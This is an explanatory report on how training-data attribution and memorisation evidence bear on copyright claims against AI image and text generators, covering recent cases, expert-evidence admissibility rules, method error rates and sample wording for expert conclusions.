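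Access means a reasonable opportunity to see or copy the work. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described the similarities that help prove copying as those due to copying rather than coincidence, independent creation or a common earlier source. It also abandoned a rule that had required less similarity when the proof of access was strong, partly because almost everyone now has access to almost everything online. Similarly, a company that trained an image generator on 5 billion pictures had access to all of them, so access does little to show which one it copied.

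If the similarity is striking enough, a court can infer copying without separate proof of access. The defendant can answer with evidence of independent creation, but unconscious copying is not a defense. In 1976 a federal court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the song "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". Showing that none of its staff had ever looked at the portrait would therefore probably not help a company.

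### Copying that does not infringe

*Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018) shows how someone can copy a photograph without infringing. Jacobus Rentmeester had photographed Michael Jordan leaping towards a basketball hoop. Nike borrowed transparencies of the picture, then commissioned its own photograph of Jordan in a similar pose. The Ninth Circuit presumed that Nike had copied his photograph, but ruled for Nike because it had not taken his particular choices of pose, angle and setting. His copyright did not cover the general idea of Jordan leaping in that style.

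The details that best prove copying may therefore matter little to whether the copying infringed. A dust spot that appears in both the portrait and the output is excellent evidence of copying, but the photographer didn't create it as expression. The photographer's copyright doesn't cover Reyes's face either, so an output that shows her recognisably, in a new pose and different light, may contain nothing it protects.

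The car-photography company EVOX is suing Stability AI, Runway and others over about 104,000 photographs. *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that three defendants argued in October 2026 that the generated images copy only a photographic "look". If a court agrees, EVOX's claim about those images would fail even with an attribution score proving that its photographs had shaped them.

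Attribution evidence may also help the defendant. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) proposes using generative models to estimate how common an expressive element is in earlier works. Copyright gives little or no protection to stock elements of a genre. If 2,000 training photographs could each have supplied the raincoat, the railings and the grey water, the defendant can argue that those features are too common to be protected.

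### Three different acts of copying

*Talkin Bout AI Generation* (2025), by Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann, describes generative AI as a supply chain with separate copyright questions at each stage.

| Claim | What the photographer has to prove | Evidence that helps | Effect of showing that the output did not depend on the portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
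| The company copied the portrait to train the model | A copy made during collection or training | The portrait in the training set, or download records | None on whether copying took place |
| The model is itself a copy | The model contains the portrait in some legally relevant form | A near-copy extracted from the model | Little, because duplicates can preserve a near-copy when one file is missing |
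| The output is a copy | The output took protected expression from the portrait | The generation record, shared accidental details, or retraining without every copy | Supports independent creation, if the test removed every copy |

The claim about training requires only proof that the work was in the training data. The main dispute in US cases is whether training is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Kaptur contrasts two rulings from June 2025 on text models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup rejected the argument that a flood of competing works counts against fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria thought that such market dilution would often decide the issue, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not adequately supported that argument. Claimants who argue dilution need sales and licensing figures. They do not have to show that any output came from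 a particular work, since the harm is competition from the outputs as a whole.

More recently, the Third Circuit ruled against a defunct legal research company over its use of Westlaw content. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

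Attribution could affect how much a successful claimant receives. US law lets claimants recover the profits that the infringement produced. A company could argue that removing one portrait would barely change its model, so the portrait earned it almost nothing. Claimants who registered their copyright in time can choose statutory damages instead, normally $750 to $30,000 per work, and avoid having to calculate those profits.

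Memorisation is the important evidence for the claim that the model is a copy. US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. If simple prompts make a model return a near-exact version of the portrait, the photographer has a serious argument that the weights meet this definition. An influence score is much weaker evidence, because a picture can affect the weights without being recoverable from them.

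### Does unattributability refute access?

Dai and Gifford found that removing any one image, person or artist from the training data often leaves an output nearly unchanged. They write that this "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", and that a company could therefore use copyrighted works to make market substitutes if it trained on enough of them.

Access means having an opportunity to copy a work. If the company trained on the portrait, the training set proves it had that opportunity, even if the model produces the same output after the portrait is removed. Similarly, a student who had the textbook open during an exam had access to it, even if they would have given the same answers with it closed.

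The finding is relevant to independent creation instead, and the legal article that Dai and Gifford cite helps to show why. It discusses *NEC v. Intel*, a 1989 case about the low-level code inside computer chips. The engineer who wrote NEC's disputed code had studied Intel's. NEC hired another engineer, who had not seen Intel's code, to write a new version under "clean room" conditions. The new version also shared features with Intel's, which suggested that technical constraints had produced the similarities. This gave NEC an innocent explanation for the similarities, though it did not refute access.

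A model retrained without the portrait could play the part of the clean-room engineer. If it still generated the same picture from the same prompt and seed, the company would have evidence that the portrait did not cause the similarity. How good that evidence is depends on the test:

- **The clean model must not have trained on any version of the portrait.** A fan site's crop would contaminate it. Copying from a copy is still copying the original, so the company gains nothing by showing that the model could have learned the portrait from the crop.
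- **The test must use the disputed output and the disputed model.** Dai and Gifford's averages cannot establish how one picture from Midjourney arose.
- **The telling details must survive.** Suppose that, without the portrait, the model still draws a woman in a raincoat on a pier, but the creases in her sleeve change and the half-visible gull disappears. A similarity score for the whole picture might hardly move, yet the features that suggested copying would have depended on the portrait.

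Even a well-run test may only move the claim to another photograph. If the model copied the creases and the gull from the next frame on the same roll, the photographer probably owns the copyright in that frame too, though they may have to register it before suing in the United States.

Copying in fact also concerns what happened, while the test measures what would have happened without the portrait. These can differ when either the portrait or a copy of it would have been enough to produce the image, which is another reason to remove every copy at once.

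Dai told Yavuz that a company in court could remove a copyrighted image from its training set and show that the output stays the same. Dai found it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." A company that relies on the scale of its training set in this way is also describing how many works it copied, and Yavuz points out that it could still be liable for the training.

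According to MIT, Gifford wants companies to change their models so that they can show their outputs do not derive from individual people or works. If a company built its generator as an ensemble and grouped all copies of each work together, a low counterfactual radius would be useful evidence of independent creation.

### What legal scholars make of attribution

Grimmelmann, who did not co-author the study, told MIT that attribution, if it worked, would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. Grimmelmann thinks the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models that matter, and that courts and technologists will therefore need "other methods for assessing copying."

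That is a sensible reading, and courts already have some of those methods. Judges have long inferred copying from shared mistakes and other details that chance would rarely produce. Generation logs and extraction tests add evidence that was not available in disputes between human artists. But courts should not reject causal evidence altogether because of Grimmelmann's remark. Retraining can be informative when someone has fine-tuned a model on twenty portraits, or when the examiner can remove every copy of a work.

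Doubts about tracing predate the study. *ARTificial*, a legal essay that Bailey (2025) excerpts, calls it hard to imagine how anyone could trace the weight of a single work in LAION-5B, and compares the attempt to crediting one output to 5.85 billion copyright interests. This is a good objection to dividing up credit for every output, but a claim about a near-copy of one photograph doesn't require dividing credit.

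Other scholars question whether causal tests fit copyright at all. The debate began with a 2023 proposal by the computer scientists Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, who called a model "near access-free" if it behaves much like one trained without a given work. In its strictest form, the condition is

$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,p_{-C}(y\mid x)$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model generates output $y$ from prompt $x$, $p_{-C}$ is the same probability for a model trained without the work $C$, and $k$ limits how far the two can differ. With $k=3$, the real model is at most eight times as likely to produce any given picture as the one trained without $C$. If the model trained without the portrait would produce a near-copy once in a billion attempts, the real one would do so at most eight times in a billion.

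The legal scholars Niva Elkin-Koren and Uri Hacohen, writing with the computer scientists Roi Livni and Shay Moran, objected that such tests come from research on privacy. These tests can detect copying that copyright allows, such as taking facts, ideas or common elements. They warned that using one as the legal standard could undermine copyright's aims. Their objection is compatible with Grimmelmann's view, which was about copying rather than infringement. It means that a court would still have much to decide even with a perfect attribution method.

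In 2025 the computer scientist Aloni Cohen showed that a model can satisfy the near-access-free condition and still let users obtain verbatim copies. Cohen's own clean-room guarantee requires training data in which no copyrighted material appears in more than one item. Web collections are full of reposted photographs, so they would rarely meet that requirement.

### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

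The leading English case decided much less about tracing than you might expect from its fame. Getty sued Stability AI in January 2023. According to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Getty alleged that Stability had trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on 12 million of Getty's photographs, videos and illustrations, including 7.3 million copyright works. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025.

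| Getty's claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training copied its works in the UK | Abandoned | Getty had no evidence that training took place there |
| Outputs copied its works | Abandoned | Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty relied on |
| Stability infringed its database right | Abandoned | The claim depended on the same allegations about training and outputs |
| The model is an infringing copy | Failed, now under appeal | Getty accepted that the model stores no copies |
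| Watermarks in outputs infringed its trade marks | Succeeded in small part | Some early versions generated recognisable watermarks |
| Outputs amounted to passing off | Not decided | The judge made no determination |

The court therefore never ruled on whether any output had copied a Getty photograph, or whether training in the UK would have infringed. The judge later required that the court's order make clear she had not decided the abandoned copyright claims, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

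Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the model available there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act. But she held that a model that had never contained a copy of the works could not be an infringing copy. She distinguished between dealing in a copy and dealing in the product of a process that may have involved infringement (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

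The judge noted that Getty had not argued that Stable Diffusion stores copies (quoted in Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap*). Getty could have presented near-copies extracted from the model and argued that it had memorised those pictures. Another claimant with such evidence could still make that argument.

Getty won only on trade mark infringement, for isolated, historic outputs whose watermarks displayed versions of the ISTOCK mark and, for version 2.1 of the model, the GETTY IMAGES mark. Stability had argued that Getty contrived to produce these outputs. According to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge held Stability responsible because the outputs depended on the model's functions, which depended on training data that Stability had chosen. She left open the possibility of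 holding users responsible if they deliberately seek infringing outputs.

A trade mark claimant needs the mark to appear in the generated image, not a copy of any particular photograph, so it hardly matters that a watermark doesn't identify which photograph it came from.

### The appeal on "infringing copy"

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 and refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark finding, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Some published summaries get this wrong, including one by CMS that names Stability as the party with permission to appeal on copyright, so a lawyer should cite the order itself, [2025] EWHC 3343 (Ch).

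The appeal concerns section 27(3) of the Act, under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argues that making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have involved copying its photographs, and that this is enough to make the model an infringing copy. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* reports Getty's complaint that the judge gave too little weight to the provision's explicit wording.

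Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) identifies two likely questions on appeal: whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contained none. Getty's earlier position makes it much harder for Getty to win on the second, and the judge granted permission to appeal on what she called a "pure question of law". Pinsent Masons reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. No judgment appears to have come out by 5 December.

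If Getty wins, a photographer would probably need to prove only that training used the portrait and that making the model in the UK would have infringed, and would not need to attribute individual outputs. If Getty loses because the court rules that an infringing copy must contain the work, photographers will need evidence that the model memorised their pictures.

Getty is also suing in California. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson allowed most of that case to proceed, including the copyright claim over more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). According to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*, Getty plans to use factual findings from the English judgment in the California case, including the finding that training in the United States used its works. The dispute over where training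 took place damaged Getty's English case but should be much less of an obstacle in California.

### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result about a text model. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, complained that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in outputs. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who had typed simple prompts.

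The court found memorisation by comparing the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's outputs. It ruled out coincidence because of the lyrics' length and complexity. This resembles US reasoning about copying, since the training data established access and the similarities were too close for independent creation.

The two judgments differ in law, but they also rest on different evidence. Unlike Getty, GEMA argued that the models stored its works, and it had outputs that supported this. The cases therefore don't show that a German and an English court would disagree about the same memorised photograph.

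For pictures, the equivalent of GEMA's evidence would be a near-copy of Reyes's portrait, generated from a short prompt without an uploaded image. Experts would probably disagree more about pictures than about texts, because deciding whether two sleeves have the same creases is harder than checking whether two texts match word for word. The Munich ruling also doesn't bind other courts, and Mills & Reeve reported that OpenAI intended to appeal.

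The EU's highest court may soon say more about outputs. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave an opinion in November 2026 in the first generative AI case to reach the court (McDermott, 2026, *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*). He suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright in news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the judges.

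### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

The artists in *Andersen* have had to strengthen their evidence about outputs. They conceded in their first complaint that an output was unlikely to closely match any specific training image. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of that complaint and doubted that their claim about outputs could survive without allegations of substantial similarity.

The amended complaint cited research that had extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. It also quoted Stability's then chief executive, who claimed that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The artists included pictures generated from prompts that used their names.

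In August 2024 Judge Orrick allowed some claims and dismissed others (Sookman, 2024). The judge found it plausible that the model is an infringing copy and that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' works. According to NYU JIPEL, both theories depend on whether the systems contain the protected works in some form, which the judge will consider again at summary judgment, when a court decides issues that do not need a trial.

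Extraction tests on the artists' own pictures would be the most useful evidence at that stage. The research they cited shows that Stable Diffusion memorised some training images, but not that it memorised theirs. Pictures generated from an artist's name show that the model associates the name with a style, but copyright doesn't protect a style by itself.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported in February that the judge had postponed the hearing from November 2026 to February 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he postponed it again in September, to 29 September 2027.

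At the same hearing he will consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class. Much the same search of the LAION lists could settle whether each artist's work was present. Proving that outputs copied each artist's work would take separate comparisons, so the output evidence may be harder to use for a class than the training evidence.

### *Disney v. Midjourney*

The studios suing Midjourney have a much clearer link between outputs and works. Their complaints set generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader beside the originals. Some prompts named the character, but others did not. Warner Bros. included pictures of its superheroes that Midjourney generated from a request for a "classic comic book superhero battle". A picture of Batman is better evidence of what the model learned if the prompt did not name him.

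Copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as individual drawings or film frames, so the studios don't have to show which frame of Darth Vader influenced an output. Removing one frame from the training data would probably change nothing, because thousands of other pictures show the same helmet. The more useful test is to remove every picture of the character, including merchandise and fan art. Nobody would expect a model trained without any of them to invent Darth Vader independently, so Dai and Gifford's findings do little to help Midjourney dispute copying in fact.

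The court-approved protocol for copying Midjourney's training data should let the studios confirm which pictures the company used. The logs can show what users asked for, how often the characters appeared and whether anyone uploaded a picture of the characters first. This evidence could matter more to liability than an influence score, because the parties also disagree about how responsible Midjourney is for what its users do.

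Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that in August 2026 the studios were opposing Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case. Midjourney relied on a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios answered that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. Logged prompts naming Darth Vader would show what users wanted, but the studios would need other evidence, such as Midjourney's advertising or internal messages, to show what the company intended.

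## Reporting the result and having it admitted as expert evidence

Before a jury hears an expert explain how a picture was traced, a judge has to decide whether the method is good enough. In US federal courts that decision falls under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

1. It will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact.
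2. It rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors, none decisive on its own, that help a judge assess a method: whether anyone has tested it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, whether it has passed peer review, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

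The fourth condition may be the hardest for tracing to meet. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a man blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals, and his experts relied partly on studies that had injected infant mice with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, reasoning that a judge may reject an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too large. An expert who tests a method on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and then gives an opinion about Midjourney is open to the same objection.

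None of the image-generator cases described so far has produced a ruling that admits or excludes training-data attribution. Getty dropped its claim about outputs before judgment, and *Andersen* and *Disney v. Midjourney* have not reached trial. The Munich court in *GEMA* compared outputs with training texts and did not need attribution scores. A lawyer should still check for rulings in less prominent cases before telling a judge that the question is new.

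### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on software, but it doesn't clearly apply to a witness who merely ran the software, such as a paralegal who uploads Ana Reyes's portrait and the disputed output to a comparison site and prints the score. The federal judiciary's evidence committee drafted Rule 707 to close that gap. It would require AI output offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four conditions.

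The committee had disputes like this one in mind. According to Law360's *AI-Generated Evidence Rule Making Way To Public Comment* (2025), an early example was software that judges whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives a similar example, a program that compares two works of art.

The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee published a draft in August 2025 and received mixed comments. The American Bar Association called the draft redundant (Lexvisio, 2026). In May 2026 the committee rewrote it, but decided to consult technology experts before publishing it again. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are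 "inching toward mothballing" the project.

This uncertainty hardly affects an expert who testifies in person. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that testifying experts already have to show that their AI tools are reliable.

The committee's draft note is still a good guide to what a judge might ask. It suggests checking whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can use the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find it unreliable, although validation studies showing a low error rate may make up for the lack of explanation. D-TRAK, a gradient method whose developers call its formula theoretically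 unjustified, would need such studies on models like the disputed one.

### The English rules

English criminal courts apply a similar test. Under the Criminal Practice Directions, reproduced in ABC Food Law's *Expert Evidence*, expert opinion must be relevant, necessary, given by a competent witness and "sufficiently reliable to be admitted". A court may consider factors such as the quality of the data and the validity of the method. The reliability condition was added in May 2023, and Morgan, in *Criminal Procedure Rules*, relays advice that reports should therefore have a methodology section. According to *Explaining and Trusting Expert Evidence*, the jury hears the opposing views once the judge finds a sufficiently reliable scientific basis.

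Most copyright disputes are civil cases, in which Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules governs expert evidence. A party needs the court's permission to rely on an expert, whose duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. The court can also order both sides to share one expert. A judge usually decides these cases without a jury, and may be more likely to give weak attribution evidence little weight than to exclude it.

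Experts in English courts should also disclose their own use of AI. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council recommended a compulsory declaration in October 2026. The following month, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who decided *Getty*, told experts to start doing so immediately. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) also describes a family case, *Cornwall Council v M*, in which the judge could not give much weight to assessments that a social worker had produced using Microsoft Copilot.

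An attribution report depends on AI throughout, so the declaration should distinguish the programs that produced the measurements from any AI assistant that helped write the report.

### Error rates for each method

The table applies *Daubert*'s error-rate factor, and Rule 702's fourth condition, to the four main methods.

| Method | Known error rate | What researchers tested | Does it carry over to the disputed model? |
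|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | With SSCD at a score of 0.75, about one flagged pair in ten is wrong | A public copy-detection test | Partly, because the expert can measure chance matches again on the disputed training set |
| Membership tests | One recent test caught 14% to 18% of used pictures at a 5% false positive rate | Four versions of Stable Diffusion | Only with trustworthy comparison pictures |
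| Influence functions | No false positive rate; DAS had a linear datamodelling score of 0.24 on generated pictures | A small CIFAR-10 model | Not to a large base model; perhaps to a fine-tuned add-on like one the expert has tested |
| Unlearning | No false positive rate; MUCS scored 0.76 to 0.90 in removal tests, where 0.5 is chance | Models making pictures up to 64 pixels wide | Same as for influence functions |

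The error rate for similarity search measures errors in detecting copies. If the expert instead uses the closest match to identify the source of an ordinary output, the relevant measure is the false attribution rate, which Dai and Gifford found increases with the size of the training set.

Some of the other *Daubert* factors favor admission, and others weigh against it. Researchers have tested all four methods, and some of the work has passed peer review. But they have not agreed on standards for testing attribution. Some published retraining tests remove a single picture, while others remove 40% of the training set or more. An opposing lawyer can also quote researchers in the field to dispute general acceptance. Serrà and colleagues consider current methods too unreliable for real-world use. They also concede that making a model forget an output "does not establish a causal relation" from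 a training picture to that output, although earlier studies found that the two effects were correlated.

A judge should probably admit a well-run similarity search as evidence of resemblance. The judge should probably exclude an influence or unlearning score if the expert offers it as proof that one portrait changed an output of a large commercial model. The expert could still use the score for a more modest purpose, such as explaining why the examiner chose certain pictures to remove before retraining. Retraining is easier to defend because the expert can measure its random variation on the disputed model itself.

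### From a match to a probability

Suppose an examiner tests a matching method on pairs of pictures whose history is known. The method reports a match for 90% of true copies and 0.1% of non-copies. The likelihood ratio shows how strongly a match supports copying:

$$LR=\frac{\Pr(\text{match}\mid\text{copy})}{\Pr(\text{match}\mid\text{no copy})}=\frac{0.90}{0.001}=900$$

A match is therefore 900 times as probable if the output copies the portrait as it is if the output does not. This doesn't mean that the odds of copying are 900 to 1. Those odds also depend on how plausible copying was before anyone saw the match, which is called the prior:

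$$\text{odds after the match}=LR\times\text{prior odds}=900\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=0.09$$

Odds of 0.09 are a probability of 0.09 ÷ 1.09, or about 8%. If one of 10,001 pictures is the true source, the method has a 90% chance of flagging it but also flags about 10 of the other 10,000, so most of the matches are wrong.

The same match leads to very different conclusions depending on the prior:

| Prior odds of copying | Probability after the match |
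|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 98.9% |
| 1 to 100 | 90% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 to 1 million | 0.09% |

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to prove that copying is more likely than not. Without other evidence, a likelihood ratio of 900 meets that standard only if the prior odds of copying are better than 1 to 900.

The prior odds come from all the evidence except the match. If the output copied one of 11 portraits in a fine-tuning set, and nothing else distinguishes them, the prior odds for each are 1 to 10. If it could have copied any of a million pictures, the odds for each are about 1 to a million. A prompt that repeats one portrait's unusual caption would raise the odds for that portrait. Proof that neither the portrait nor any copy of it was in the training set, and that nobody uploaded one, would reduce them to almost zero.

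The judge or jury decides the prior, because setting it means weighing evidence outside the expert's field. The expert should report the ratio, and perhaps a table like the one above, but should not choose a row. The Crown Prosecution Service similarly tells English prosecutors that expert evidence is "merely one tool to be used in proving a case". English courts are wary of these calculations. In *R v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal disapproved of asking jurors to apply the formula themselves, and in *R v T* (2010) it criticised a footwear expert who had calculated ratios without sufficiently reliable data.

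A likelihood ratio depends on the comparison group used to calculate it. The 0.1% might come from random pairs of photographs. If 5% of other pictures of women in yellow raincoats on piers match the output, using those pictures as the comparison group lowers the ratio from 900 to 18. A small test also leaves a wide margin of error. If the 0.1% represents one false match among 1,000 non-copies, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 160 and 35,000.

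An expert should multiply the ratios from several tests only if the tests are independent. Two independent tests with ratios of 900 would together give 810,000, but an SSCD score and a pixel comparison both measure resemblance, so the second adds much less than that. Influence and unlearning scores usually have no ratio to multiply, because nobody has measured how often a true source and an irrelevant picture would each get a given score on a large commercial model. The expert should not invent a ratio for them.

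### How an opposing expert attacks the work

One common line of attack is that the examiner chose the method after seeing the results. An examiner who tries five similarity measures with four thresholds each has 20 chances to find something. If each had a 5% false positive rate and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

In practice the results would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. The same problem arises when an examiner generates hundreds of pictures from different seeds and shows the court only the best one. The safeguard is a written protocol that fixes the measures, thresholds, seeds and number of attempts. The examiner should send it to the other side before running any test, then report every run, including the failures. If an unexpected problem forces a change, the report should also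 give the original result.

An examiner who knows which portrait belongs to the client may also see similarities that a stranger would miss. To prevent this, a colleague can mix the portrait with 19 similar photographs and remove the names. The examiner then picks the one closest to the output. If the portrait is no closer than the others, the examiner has a one in 20 chance of picking it. The other photographs must be good alternatives, because a woman in a yellow raincoat would be easy to pick out from 19 pictures of men in suits. The colleague should also include trials in which none of the photographs is the source, to see how often the examiner claims a match anyway.

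The two sides often have unequal access. A company's expert may have the weights, the training data and thousands of chips, while the photographer's expert has a subscription to the public service. If the company reports that retraining without the portrait left the output unchanged, the photographer needs to be able to check that result. A judge should be reluctant to rely on an experiment that only one side could perform, so both experts should work on files with the same hashes and have enough computing time to repeat the important tests. If that would cost too much, the court could appoint a neutral expert to run a protocol that both sides have agreed on.

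Someone may also have manipulated the attribution scores. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri showed that whoever trains a classifier can change the influence scores of chosen training examples while keeping the classifier about as accurate. A company facing a lawsuit would have a motive to do this. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), Xinhe Wang and colleagues showed that people who contribute data can alter it to greatly increase the credit that an attribution method gives them, and a photographer paid according to attribution scores would have a motive to do so.

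Neither study tested image generators, so they are only a warning about what may be possible there. An examiner can take several precautions:

- Ask for a hash of the weights recorded before the dispute began, and check that the weights supplied match it and regenerate the disputed picture.
- Compare the training file with an original from the photographer's camera or a web archive, to find later alterations.
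- Repeat the attribution with a method that works on a different principle. Changes designed to fool a gradient method may not fool a similarity search.
- Retrain without the portrait if possible. Retraining doesn't use attribution scores at all, although a contributor who had altered the training pictures could still have affected the model.

### Wording the conclusion

A conclusion should name one of the four claims (presence, resemblance, dependence or depiction), give the result and what it was compared with, and state what remains unresolved. Words such as "strong" mean different things to different readers, so the numbers should appear beside them. The figures in these examples are invented.

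A strong finding on **dependence**, for an add-on fine-tuned on twenty portraits:

> The results provide strong evidence that the disputed picture depended on Ms Reyes's portrait. The add-on was retrained 100 times on all twenty portraits, 100 times without this portrait, and 100 times without a different one. The prompt, generation seed and other settings stayed the same. The half-visible gull and the creases in the sleeve appeared in all 100 pictures made with the full set, in none of those made without this portrait, and in all 100 made without the other one. This conclusion applies only to those details and does not address whether the picture infringes copyright.

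At six minutes per run, as in Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, these tests would take about 30 hours on one machine.

A weak finding on **depiction**, from a face comparison:

> The results weakly support the view that the disputed picture depicts Ms Reyes. Its face was compared with photographs of her and given a similarity score. Of 100 generated pictures known to depict women of similar age and appearance, 80 scored at least as high when compared with photographs of the women they depicted. Of 200 photographs of other such women, 40 matched Ms Reyes at least as closely as the disputed picture did. The result is therefore about four times as probable if the picture depicts her as if it depicts someone else. It does not show which photographs, if any, supplied the likeness.

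An inconclusive finding on **presence**, from a membership test:

> The test did not establish whether the company trained its model on Ms Reyes's portrait. The portrait did not reach the threshold fixed before testing, which 1% of unused comparison photographs reach. On a similar model, the test missed 85 of 100 photographs known to have been used in training. A negative result is therefore almost as probable if the company used the portrait (85%) as if it did not (99%), and should not be read as evidence that the portrait was left out.
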